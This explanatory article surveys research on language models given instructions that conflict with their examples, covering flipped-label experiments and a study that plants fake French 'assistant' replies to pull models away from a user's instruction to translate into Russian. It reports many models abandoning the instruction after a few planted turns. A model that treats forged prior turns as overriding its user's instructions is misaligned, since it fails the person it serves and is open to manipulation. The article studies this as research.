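# When Stated Instructions and Demonstrated Examples Point to Different Tasks

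## What does it mean for an instruction and its examples to disagree?

People tell AI systems what to do mainly by stating a task in words (an instruction) or by showing instances of it (demonstrations, or examples). Many people supply both, and the two usually agree. When they disagree, the system has to act on one of them or find a reading that reconciles them. This problem comes up with chatbots, with robots that learn from recorded movements, and in the theory of how a machine should work out what a person wants.

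A user asks a chatbot to translate every question into Russian, then writes, "Who wrote 'Anna Karenina'?" The reply is the same question in French: "Qui a écrit 'Anna Karénine' ?" The user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and that question also comes back in French, as do several more. Then the user asks how many teeth an adult human has. The chatbot can follow the instruction and reply "Skol'ko zubov u vzroslogo cheloveka?" or follow the examples and reply "Combien de dents un adulte humain a-t-il ?" Camassa and Shiller (2026) built this conversation as an experiment in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, planting the French replies and varying how many there were.

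### How a language model continues a prompt

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its input is the prompt: everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the conversation so far. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a token that marks a stop. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

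*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The instruction and the examples both sit inside *x*. Each affects the reply only by making some tokens more probable and others less so.

The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that developers adjust in training. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue it by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since the document could plausibly be a list of questions.

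Examples can still get a base model to do useful tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared three ways of setting a task: "few-shot", with as many demonstrations as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100; "one-shot", with a single demonstration; and "zero-shot", with only an instruction. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. Picking up a task from examples in this way is called in-context learning, and *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can work even for patterns absent from the training data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets it as pattern completion. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each with its French translation, and then one English sentence alone, the continuation that fits the pattern is a French translation of that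 sentence.

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes an early version, in which researchers took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten natural-language templates for each, and trained a model on the result. They left whole types of task out of this training to test whether the model would follow instructions for them. A model trained this way answers the question about France with "Paris".

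Instruction tuning hardly changes the training objective, though. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it scores the model on next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but counts only the response tokens. Developers usually add further stages, such as reinforcement learning from people's ratings of replies. The resulting model still continues text. Its training makes a reply that follows the instruction a likely continuation, but a long run of French replies can also make another French reply likely.

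The prior is what the model's training would lead it to predict or do before it sees the instruction or the examples. For the question about teeth, an ordinary chatbot's prior is to answer "32". The instruction and the French replies both go against this prior because they call for translating the question instead of answering it, and they differ only in which language to translate it into.

Chat systems divide the prompt into messages with roles. The system message contains background instructions that the user usually does not see, user messages contain what the user writes, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Code called the chat template joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message starts and which role it has. In the translation prompt, the system message is only "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message contains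 both the instruction and the first question, and the assistant messages contain the French text.

The model wrote none of that French. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. The template puts the same marker before planted and real replies, so the model receives a record in which it appears to have been translating into French all along. Planted replies that show a behaviour other than the instructed one are contrary turns.

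### Four conflicts that share a name

In the translation prompt, the examples conflict with an explicit instruction. Researchers also use "conflict" to describe at least three other situations, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the others.

Examples can contradict a model's prior without contradicting any instruction. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels, so that a glowing review is labeled "negative" and a damning one "positive", and the user has not said what the labels mean. The examples then conflict only with what the model learned in training about how people use those two words.

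*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) classes this as a "context-memory" conflict, because material in the prompt contradicts knowledge stored in the weights. Its other category, "inter-context" conflict, covers demonstrations that contradict one another. The translation prompt fits neither category well. Both sides of the disagreement are in the prompt, and the French replies are consistent with one another. They contradict the instruction, a general statement about the whole task, which is a different kind of evidence from a few examples. A demonstration also doesn't have to be a question with its answer. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) pairs an instruction about how to interpret a word with a passage that uses the word differently.

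With robots, the demonstrations usually come during training, not in the prompt. A vision-language-action model is a robot controller that takes camera images and a worded command and outputs movements. Engineers train it on recordings of the robot doing tasks, and those recordings later affect its behavior only through its weights, as part of its prior. If the arm lifted the mug in every recording that had a mug and a sponge on the table, the command "pick up the sponge" has to overcome a learned tendency to lift the mug, and nobody can remove that tendency by deleting an example from the prompt.

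The last conflict is between the words and the conduct of an overseer, the person whose wishes the system is meant to carry out. For example, someone tells a shopping assistant that they want to give up sugar, then orders dessert most evenings. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices suggest they want a revealed preference. People normally choose the examples in a prompt to convey a task, but this person didn't order the desserts to teach the assistant anything, and conduct includes lapses and habits that people may regret. We can therefore learn very little about whether the assistant should buy dessert from the fact that a model sticks to Russian after fifty French replies.

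### Contradiction and ambiguity

OpenAI's *Optimize Prompts*, a guide with code for repairing faulty prompts, defines a contradiction as two clauses that cannot both be followed, and excludes clauses that merely overlap. The guide checks separately for examples that break the prompt's rules. In one case, the rule is to reply only "yes" or "no", but a sample reply to "Is the sky blue?" starts explaining wavelengths. In another, replies must be in JSON, a structured data format, but the sample reply to a question about the largest US city is just "New York City".

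Many prompts whose instruction and examples seem to disagree are only ambiguous. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and then gives Egypt. It also states the task in words, which is to map a country to its capital. But Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are also the largest cities in their countries, so the examples fit both tasks. Cairo is the answer for Egypt either way, but Australia's capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney. If the user's instruction is to name the largest city, the right answer for Australia is Sydney, and the three examples are still correct. Adding a fourth example that pairs Australia with Canberra would create a contradiction, because the instructed task would no longer fit all the examples.

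An instruction and its examples disagree when the instructed task is incompatible with at least one example. If the task is compatible with every example, the instruction narrows down what the examples left open. If it isn't, no answer to the next question can both follow the instruction and continue the pattern in the examples, at least wherever the instructed task and the demonstrated task give different answers. In the translation prompt, the instruction and examples disagree. Replying in both languages would not resolve this, because the user asked for a Russian translation and every example is in French alone.

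The test assumes that the examples are separate instances of one task. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) recommends examples for jobs such as producing an unusual format, where a description would be clumsy, but warns that a model processes them as a whole and may treat them as a sequence to continue. A sufficiently contrived task can also fit almost any set of examples. "Reply in French for a while and then switch to Russian" is compatible with every French reply in the translation prompt, and with the right background information it is the correct reading.

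### Why the two come apart

Conflicts of this kind have ordinary causes, and the right answer to the question about teeth depends on which one is at work.

The instruction may be a mistake. Perhaps the user reused an old prompt and forgot to change "Russian" to "French", in which case the answer should be in French. OpenAI describes a similar case, where a user forgets a "not", and tells its models to set aside instructions they suspect are mistaken. Models can also come up with this explanation themselves. Camassa and Shiller print the written reasoning of one model they tested in 2026, Hermes-4 70B. After seeing 43 French replies, it considered whether the user had got the instruction wrong, which was a plausible guess given what it could see in the conversation.

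The examples may be the mistake instead. Someone may have pasted in replies from the wrong file, in which case the answer should be in Russian. The repair code in OpenAI's guide assumes that the examples are wrong. When a sample reply breaks an explicit rule, the program rewrites the reply to fit the rule. That is a sensible default when a developer is tidying up a prompt and can check the result and object. But if the examples were correct and the instruction contained a typo, the program would silently rewrite the examples to match the typo.

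The instruction and the examples may also both be right, with the user having left out an exception. Suppose the user wants Russian in general but French for anything that goes to an office in Paris, and all the examples happened to be for Paris. The answer about teeth should then be in French if it is going to Paris and in Russian otherwise. Always following the instruction, or always following the examples, would put some answers in the wrong language. Unwritten exceptions like this are common in workplaces, where the written rule covers the usual case and people learn the rest by watching.

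An instruction can also go out of date. If the user wanted Russian last month but has since switched to French without editing the first message, French is correct. OpenAI has a rule that an instruction in a later message overrides an earlier one from a source with the same authority, but the rule doesn't apply here because the change appears only in the replies, not in a later instruction. The examples can go out of date just as easily. If the user changed the instruction from French to Russian and left the old replies in place, the answer should be in Russian, even though the prompt could be word for word the same as in the first case.

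Finally, someone may have set up the conflict on purpose, as Camassa and Shiller did. In one version of their prompt, they told the model that they would hardcode the assistant's outputs, that the hardcoding would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to follow the original instruction. Given that explanation, the French replies are no longer evidence of what the user wants, and the model should plainly reply in Russian. The explanation makes the contrived task from above, French for a while and then Russian, the natural reading.

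When the cause isn't clear from the prompt, the system can ask. OpenAI wants its models to lean towards asking before any action that could have serious consequences, and otherwise to make a safe guess and state their assumption. A wrong translation does little harm, so a chatbot could reply in Russian and add a line asking whether the user meant French. That works less well when the reply goes straight to another program and nobody reads the question.

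Which source a model follows is therefore a separate question from which it should follow. Experimenters can measure the first with an instruction-following rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the instruction says rather than what the examples show. In the translation experiment, a Russian reply scores 1 and a French reply scores 0, which is fair because the experimenters know they chose the French examples to conflict with the instruction. But if a user had typed "Russian" by accident in the same conversation, a model with a perfect score would answer in the wrong language every time.

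## Do models learn the task the examples show when the labels are flipped?

The oldest experiments on conflicting examples mostly leave out the instruction. The researcher gives a language model some film reviews with flipped labels, adds a new review, and checks which label comes next. If the new review is glowing, an answer of "positive" means the model has kept to its prior, the usual meaning of the word, while "negative" means it has picked up the mapping in the examples. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about which of these happens, and about whether models learn anything from the labels in a prompt. The models in the studies from before 2025 are now outdated, but later researchers still use the studies' tests and argue over their conclusions.

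### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the dispute with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They compared prompts with no examples, 16 correctly labeled examples, and 16 randomly labeled examples on 26 datasets. In each dataset, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, as in sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. They tested six language models, each with two methods of choosing an answer, which they count as 12 models. The smallest had 774 million parameters (weights) and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

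Correctly labeled examples helped, as expected, but random labels surprisingly helped almost as much. They lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points for the more common of the two methods, which picks the most probable label given the input. The researchers concluded that examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are allowed and how to format them, and that the model then does the task using what it already knows.

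Random labels are a weak test of conflict, though. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, and the wrong ones don't consistently define a different task. A model that ignores them and relies on its prior is doing about as well as it can. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, which is a full flip when there are only two labels. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% in performance.

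Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the random-label result on newer small models and then gave all eight examples the same label. In one task, every example was labeled "cat" and the test item described a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these test items right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none right when all eight were. Eight identical labels fit the simple task of always answering "cat". So the 2022 result holds for labels with no pattern, but it would be a mistake to extend it to labels that follow a wrong pattern.

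*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) describes two earlier follow-ups that qualified the original finding about randomized labels. Yoo and colleagues (2022) repeated the randomization and found that its effect varied significantly between tasks and models. Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguished between using examples to help a model recognize a task it already knows, where the labels hardly matter, and using them to teach it a new mapping, where the labels do matter. They also found that larger models react more to random labels.

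### Flipped labels and how to read the scores

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, put the examples in direct conflict with the prior. They used six datasets with two labels each. For every test item, they drew a fresh set of 32 examples, 16 per class, and they varied the share of flipped example labels from none to all. They did not flip the labels of the test items.

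Accuracy in this design therefore measures how often the model's answers agree with the usual meaning of the labels, so a low score means the model followed the examples. With correct examples, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 90.3%. With flipped examples, it would have scored 90.3% again if it had ignored the flip, and 9.7% if it had learned the flip perfectly, because all its answers would have reversed, including the 9.7% that were wrong. It actually scored 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time and had moved about 84% of the way from ignoring the flip to learning it perfectly.

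Scores near 50% are harder to interpret because the model may be following the examples half the time, guessing, or giving every input the same label. The GPT-3 models scored about 50% even with every label flipped, which Wei, Wei and colleagues took to mean that the examples could cancel the prior but not reverse it.

Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped, but larger ones did. The accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell to 31%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override priors appears with scale. They noted that this was far from obvious, since larger models presumably have stronger priors to override.

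They also ran the tasks with "foo" and "bar" as labels, so that the labels' usual meaning could neither help nor hurt. This reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, and only the version with 540 billion did well.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Yet no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance on flipped labels, even when every label was flipped. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning a new mapping but also strengthened their tendency to use familiar labels in the usual way.

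I would not generalize this result to all instruction tuning, because it comes from one family of models and one training recipe. OpenAI also trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, and one of them, text-davinci-002, reversed many of its answers. Wei, Wei and colleagues left InstructGPT out of this comparison because they could not tell which base models it came from.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed the effect of size in both base and chat models, using 16 examples. It describes the behavior less favorably, as larger models being more easily affected by noise. Both descriptions are fair, because a model that follows swapped labels is the better learner if someone swapped them on purpose but gives wrong answers if the swap was a data-entry error.

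### Accuracy and confidence

Kossen and colleagues disagreed with both views. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of each label, as well as which label was most probable, for every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

Suppose two models both answer "negative" to a glowing review after seeing flipped examples, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 60%. Their accuracy is the same. Their uncertainty is not, and entropy measures it:

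*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible labels *y*. With natural logarithms, the first model has an entropy of about 0.20 and the second about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels. If the program samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the second model will give its less likely label 40% of the time.

Measured this way, random labels made predictions worse in almost every case where correct examples had beaten guessing, and for LLaMA-2-70B they did so on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little of this effect. Min and colleagues' study looked only at the top answers, stopped at 16 examples, and had only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. On some of its tasks, the models may also have been close to guessing from the start.

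Kossen and colleagues then built a task that no model could have been trained on. They took 109 private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models which author had written each one. All the LLaMA-2 models beat chance, so they must have learned something from the labels.

The researchers scored answers against the flipped labels, so a high score means the model followed the examples. Models beat chance, and the researchers say their results contradict the claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models' confidence leveled off, and it stayed lower than with normal labels even when the prompt was full of examples. On film reviews, the gap in entropy was 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.17 for LLaMA-2-70B. The larger model did not always have the smaller gap. On a set of news articles with four topics, where flipping meant shifting every label by one, the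 gap was 0.75 for the 7B model and 1.00 for the 70B model.

With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned either assignment about equally well, more slowly than with the normal labels but faster than with the flipped ones. This suggests that the meanings of the label words make the flipped labels harder to learn.

Kossen and colleagues disagree with Wei, Wei and colleagues partly about what counts as overriding a prior. Wei, Wei and colleagues test whether the model's top answer changes. Kossen and colleagues test whether the model eventually treats the flipped mapping as it would any other, and none of their models did. A model that gives the flipped label a probability of 60% would meet only the first standard.

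The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues compared prompts that switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through, prompts that switched the other way, and prompts that alternated. By the end, each prompt had included equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, but the predictions leaned towards whichever mapping had come last.

They also tried telling the model about the flip, in a sentence before the examples that began "In the following" and ended with "negative means positive and positive means negative", "ignore all prior knowledge", or "flip the meaning for all answers". This worked best on film reviews with LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, where the announcement helped when there were few examples, especially in the first and third wordings. Performance then sometimes dipped as the number of examples grew, and the researchers thought the model might be forgetting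 the announcement. With many examples, none of the wordings gave any advantage. The wordings had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B, however many examples there were.

In this experiment, the instruction and the examples both called for flipped labels, but the model's prior still limited how well it flipped them. The researchers suspected that more capable models might flip every label correctly from the instruction alone.

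### Training a model to use the examples

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) attributed Flan-PaLM's trouble with flipped labels to ordinary instruction tuning, where the instruction and the label words already reveal the task, so a model can do well in training without using the examples. Their remedy, symbol tuning, is a further round of training on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words and letter combinations from a pool of about 30,000. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 examples per class, and the model could work out what a symbol stood for only from those examples.

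They then tested Flan-PaLM on datasets it had not seen in tuning, with four examples per class. They flipped the labels of both the examples and the test items, so high scores again mean that the model followed the examples. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion, and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. None of the training prompts had contained flipped labels.

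This is good evidence that Flan-PaLM failed because of its training rather than a limit on what the model could do. Still, the gains were large partly because the scores started so low. After symbol tuning, average scores were only around chance, roughly where PaLM had been before instruction tuning, although the models did much better than chance on a few datasets. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, which have an instruction and meaningful labels, from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly.

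*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) shows a similar gap between prompting and training. In one test, a model had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, answering "No" if it does and "Yes" if it doesn't. Putting examples in the prompt worked very badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

### Whether small models can flip

Krishna Kumar (2025) argued in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot learn flipped labels from a prompt. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

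It could not have come out any other way. The paper defines the rate as the share of predictions that match both the true label *y*\* and the flipped label *ỹ*:

*P*(prediction = *y*\* and prediction = *ỹ*)

A flipped label always differs from the true one, so no prediction can match both. A model that learned the flip perfectly would also score zero.

The paper's accuracy figures are much more useful. Krishna Kumar left the test labels unflipped, so these scores read like those of Wei, Wei and colleagues, with less than 50% meaning that the model mostly followed the examples. These are the results on two sets of film reviews with eight examples:

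| Model | SST-2, correct labels | SST-2, flipped labels | IMDB, correct labels | IMDB, flipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 95.0% | 57.4% |

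The base version of Llama gave the flipped label to about 63% of the SST-2 reviews, so at least one small model can do what the title rules out. Gemma-3-4B mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings. The experiment stopped at eight examples, a quarter of the number Wei, Wei and colleagues used, and scores were often still falling at that point. Base Llama's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 66.4% with four flipped examples to 37.4% with eight, and this study doesn't show what would have happened with 32.

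A score below 50% does not always mean that a model has learned the flipped labels. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.8% with eight flipped examples, but it scored only 42.9% with correct ones. With a single example, it scored 33.5% when the label was flipped and 33.6% when the label was correct. The model was probably giving nearly the same answer every time.

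In tasks with more than two labels, changing the labels in the examples can disrupt a model's answers without teaching it the new mapping. On news topics, where each label moved along by one, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the label the examples called for only 20.8% of the time. The remaining third or so of its answers matched neither.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that small models can learn from flipped labels. It included models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, some built on Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. All the models improved with examples when scored against the flipped answers, though models with attention improved the most. A model can improve without giving the flipped label most of the time, but the improvement is hard to reconcile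 with the idea that the meanings of labels are fixed.

### Tests on newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) has the cleanest recent measurement of the effect of model size. Gao and Gao mainly wanted to find the attention heads involved, but they also tested four sizes of Qwen3 base model with 12 examples per prompt. They wrote each prompt twice, once with normal word labels and once with the same labels swapped. For each version, they computed a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label.

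With normal labels, the examples and the usual meanings favor the same answer. With flipped labels they favor opposite answers. If *R* is the part of the margin that follows the examples and *P* the part that follows the meanings, then

normal margin = *R* + *P*

flipped margin = *R* − *P*

Half the sum of the two margins gives *R*, and half the difference gives *P*.

| Qwen3 base model | Normal margin | Flipped margin | *R* (examples) | *P* (meanings) |
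| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two parts cancel out. In the largest, a flipped margin of 1.05 corresponds to odds of nearly 3 to 1 for the label in the examples. This also helps explain the puzzle that Wei, Wei and colleagues raised. Larger models have stronger priors, since *P* grows with every step in size, but the pull of the examples grows faster.

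Gao and Gao then measured the instruction-tuned version of the model with 4 billion parameters. *R* rose to 7.30 and *P* to 6.75, so both grew by a factor of about 2.5 and their ratio hardly changed. Instruction tuning had apparently made Flan-PaLM favour the labels' usual meanings more. The later model's further training, which may have involved several stages, strengthened both effects, so instruction tuning does not always make models ignore flipped labels.

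The prior still slightly affected larger models tested in 2026. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models had to identify which of the two disturbances the experimenters had applied. Models that could already do this to some extent without examples also learned the task when the two names were swapped, but more slowly or less well than with the correct names. Qwen3-32B showed this pattern most clearly. The result fits what Kossen and colleagues found three years earlier.

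Correct examples can also help a model overcome a wrong prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models with questions about the colors and numbers of things in images, which were altered so that the answer suggested by training was wrong. Sixteen examples greatly raised the probability of the correct answer in Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4 31B, with little change on unaltered images. The labels in these examples matched the images, so the model could use the images to confirm them, which it can't do with flipped labels.

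### When the prompt also states the task

Most of these studies test examples against a model's prior, with no contrary instruction in the prompt, so a model that follows flipped labels isn't disobeying the user. If a user supplies 32 reviews with every label reversed and says nothing else, the model can reasonably conclude that the user has swapped the two labels. The results don't show what a model would do with the translation prompt, which does contain an instruction.

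Krishna Kumar's prompts come closer, because they start by asking the model to classify each review as "POS" or "NEG". That instruction, read in the ordinary way, contradicts the flipped examples. But every prompt in the study contains such an instruction, so the study can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the prior.

The same problem affects the most recent test, by Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*. Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B, had to predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids), such as whether a peptide assembles itself into larger structures. Their prompts contained instructions, a description of the task, the allowed labels, and between 120 and 328 examples. In one condition, the researchers made every example label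 wrong by swapping the labels in two-label tasks and rotating them in three-label tasks. They did not change the test labels.

Answers were scored with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every label equally, however common it is. With two equally common labels, guessing scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0.33. With wrong example labels, the average score across all the tasks and models, including two specialized classifiers, was 0.200. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 0.693 on self-assembly, the largest drop in the study. All three language models scored lower with wrong labels than with no examples on all five tasks. The two tasks with three labels are weaker evidence, because a wrong answer there may not be the one the examples called for. On the other three, scores this low suggest that the models had largely learned the reversed mapping, even though the prompt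 described the real task.

These models had much less evidence that the labels were wrong than a model reading film reviews would, because a mislabeled peptide is much harder to spot than a glowing review marked "negative." The researchers noticed that wrong labels did comparatively more damage on the one dataset too recent to have been in the models' training data. On the older datasets, the models may have remembered some of the true answers, which would have limited the damage. If a chemist pasted in a new table with its true and false columns swapped, the model would probably return mostly reversed predictions, however clearly the instruction described the property to be predicted.

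## How many contrary examples does it take to override an instruction?

One way to measure the strength of an instruction is to keep it fixed and add contrary examples until the model stops following it. Camassa and Shiller did this with the translation prompt and 15 other instructions. An earlier, much smaller puzzle had given a hint of their results.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) collects tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One task, pattern match suppression, asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", then supplies the first five (A, B, A, B, A). Continuing the alternation would give B, so the correct answer is A. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the higher probability.

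Guessing would score 50%, but most of the larger models scored zero. The only exceptions, two versions of GPT-4 and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, also did poorly. Some of the smallest models did slightly better than the large ones, possibly because they were worse at detecting the alternating pattern.

The five letters don't contradict the instruction, because a sequence that alternates and then breaks the pattern would start the same way. They gave no evidence that the user wanted anything other than what the instruction said, but the models continued the pattern anyway. The wording may be partly responsible. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "unexpected" is vague, though they add that people find the task easy.

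Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had tried the same task on the largest version of PaLM, which scored 0.1%. With one solved example in the prompt, it scored 0.2%. When that example included step-by-step reasoning to imitate, it scored 52.2%. The choice of example also mattered, since examples drawn at random from the dataset raised the score to 24.4% without any reasoning. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, a later model that can reason at length before answering, did better on this task the longer it reasoned.

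### One to fifty contrary turns

Camassa and Shiller built all their prompts like the translation prompt, so the contrary replies contradict the instruction, but there can be many more of them. They tested runs of twelve lengths: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50 contrary turns. They ran 35 trials with different questions for each combination of model, instruction and length, or 420 trials per model and instruction.

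Five of the instructions told the model to answer every question with a fixed phrase. In the neutral version, the instructed reply was "USA" and all the planted replies were "EU". The other four paired "I love being helpful" with "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" with "The earth is flat". Each phrase was the instructed reply in one version and the planted reply in another.

Eight more instructions called for free text. The model had to translate into Russian or French, write code in JavaScript or Python, adopt a casual or formal persona, or express a liking or dislike for being helpful. Again, each option was once the instruction and once the pattern. Simple programs scored the phrases, languages and code, and other language models judged the rest.

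The main results are average instruction-following rates over all twelve lengths, and the shortest length at which the rate was 50% or lower:

| Model | Fixed phrases, average | Turns to reach 50% | Free text, average | Turns to reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
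| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The median model fell to 50% after two contrary turns on fixed phrases and after six on free text. Models varied very widely around these medians, so neither figure would be a safe guess for a model outside the table. Camassa and Shiller write that six models were still above 50% on fixed phrases after three turns, but their table shows only four, the two Llamas and the two Claudes.

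The averages depend heavily on which lengths the experimenters chose. Six of the twelve lengths are eight turns or fewer, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly up to eight turns and never after that would average 50%. With lengths spaced evenly from 1 to 50, the same model would average about 16%.

General ability did little to help models resist repeated phrases. Camassa and Shiller compared their results with scores on GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, and IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Neither score correlated significantly with results on fixed phrases. Both correlated positively with results on free text, and the correlation with IFBench just missed significance (*r* = 0.55, *p* = 0.052), but 13 models are too few to be conclusive. Larger models did not always do better either. Qwen3 30B did better than Qwen3 235B on both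 kinds of instruction, and Gemma-3 12B did much better than Gemma-3 27B on fixed phrases.

Nobody knows why the Llama models did so well on fixed phrases. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns. Camassa and Shiller mention Meta's emphasis on obeying system messages as a possible reason, but this explanation doesn't fit well because the instruction was in a user message.

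A longer run of contrary turns also puts more text between the instruction and the final question, and the study has no comparison in which the replies don't contradict the instruction. Forgetting the instruction can't explain why a model stops following it after one or two short replies, but it might explain part of the decline in Llama 3.1, whose score on fixed phrases began to fall at around 30 turns and was down to 49% at 50.

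The experimenters took the most probable token at every step. When they reran six models with random sampling, the average rate on fixed phrases fell by about 5 points and the ranking hardly changed. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, so its results describe models available in early 2026.

### Repeated words and varied text

The 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average for fixed phrases and 43% for free text. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2, at 10% and 57%.

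The planted replies in these conditions differed in two obvious ways. The free-text replies changed from turn to turn, and writing them usually required some attention to the question, whereas a model can reply "USA" without reading the question. Camassa and Shiller separated these differences with follow-up tests on three models.

In one test, the model was told to read each question and classify it as "science" or "humanities", replying with that one word, while every planted reply was "economics". Following the instruction meant paying attention to the question, but the planted replies were all the same. In the other test, the replies varied, but the model was told to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the planted replies were about geography, or the other way round.

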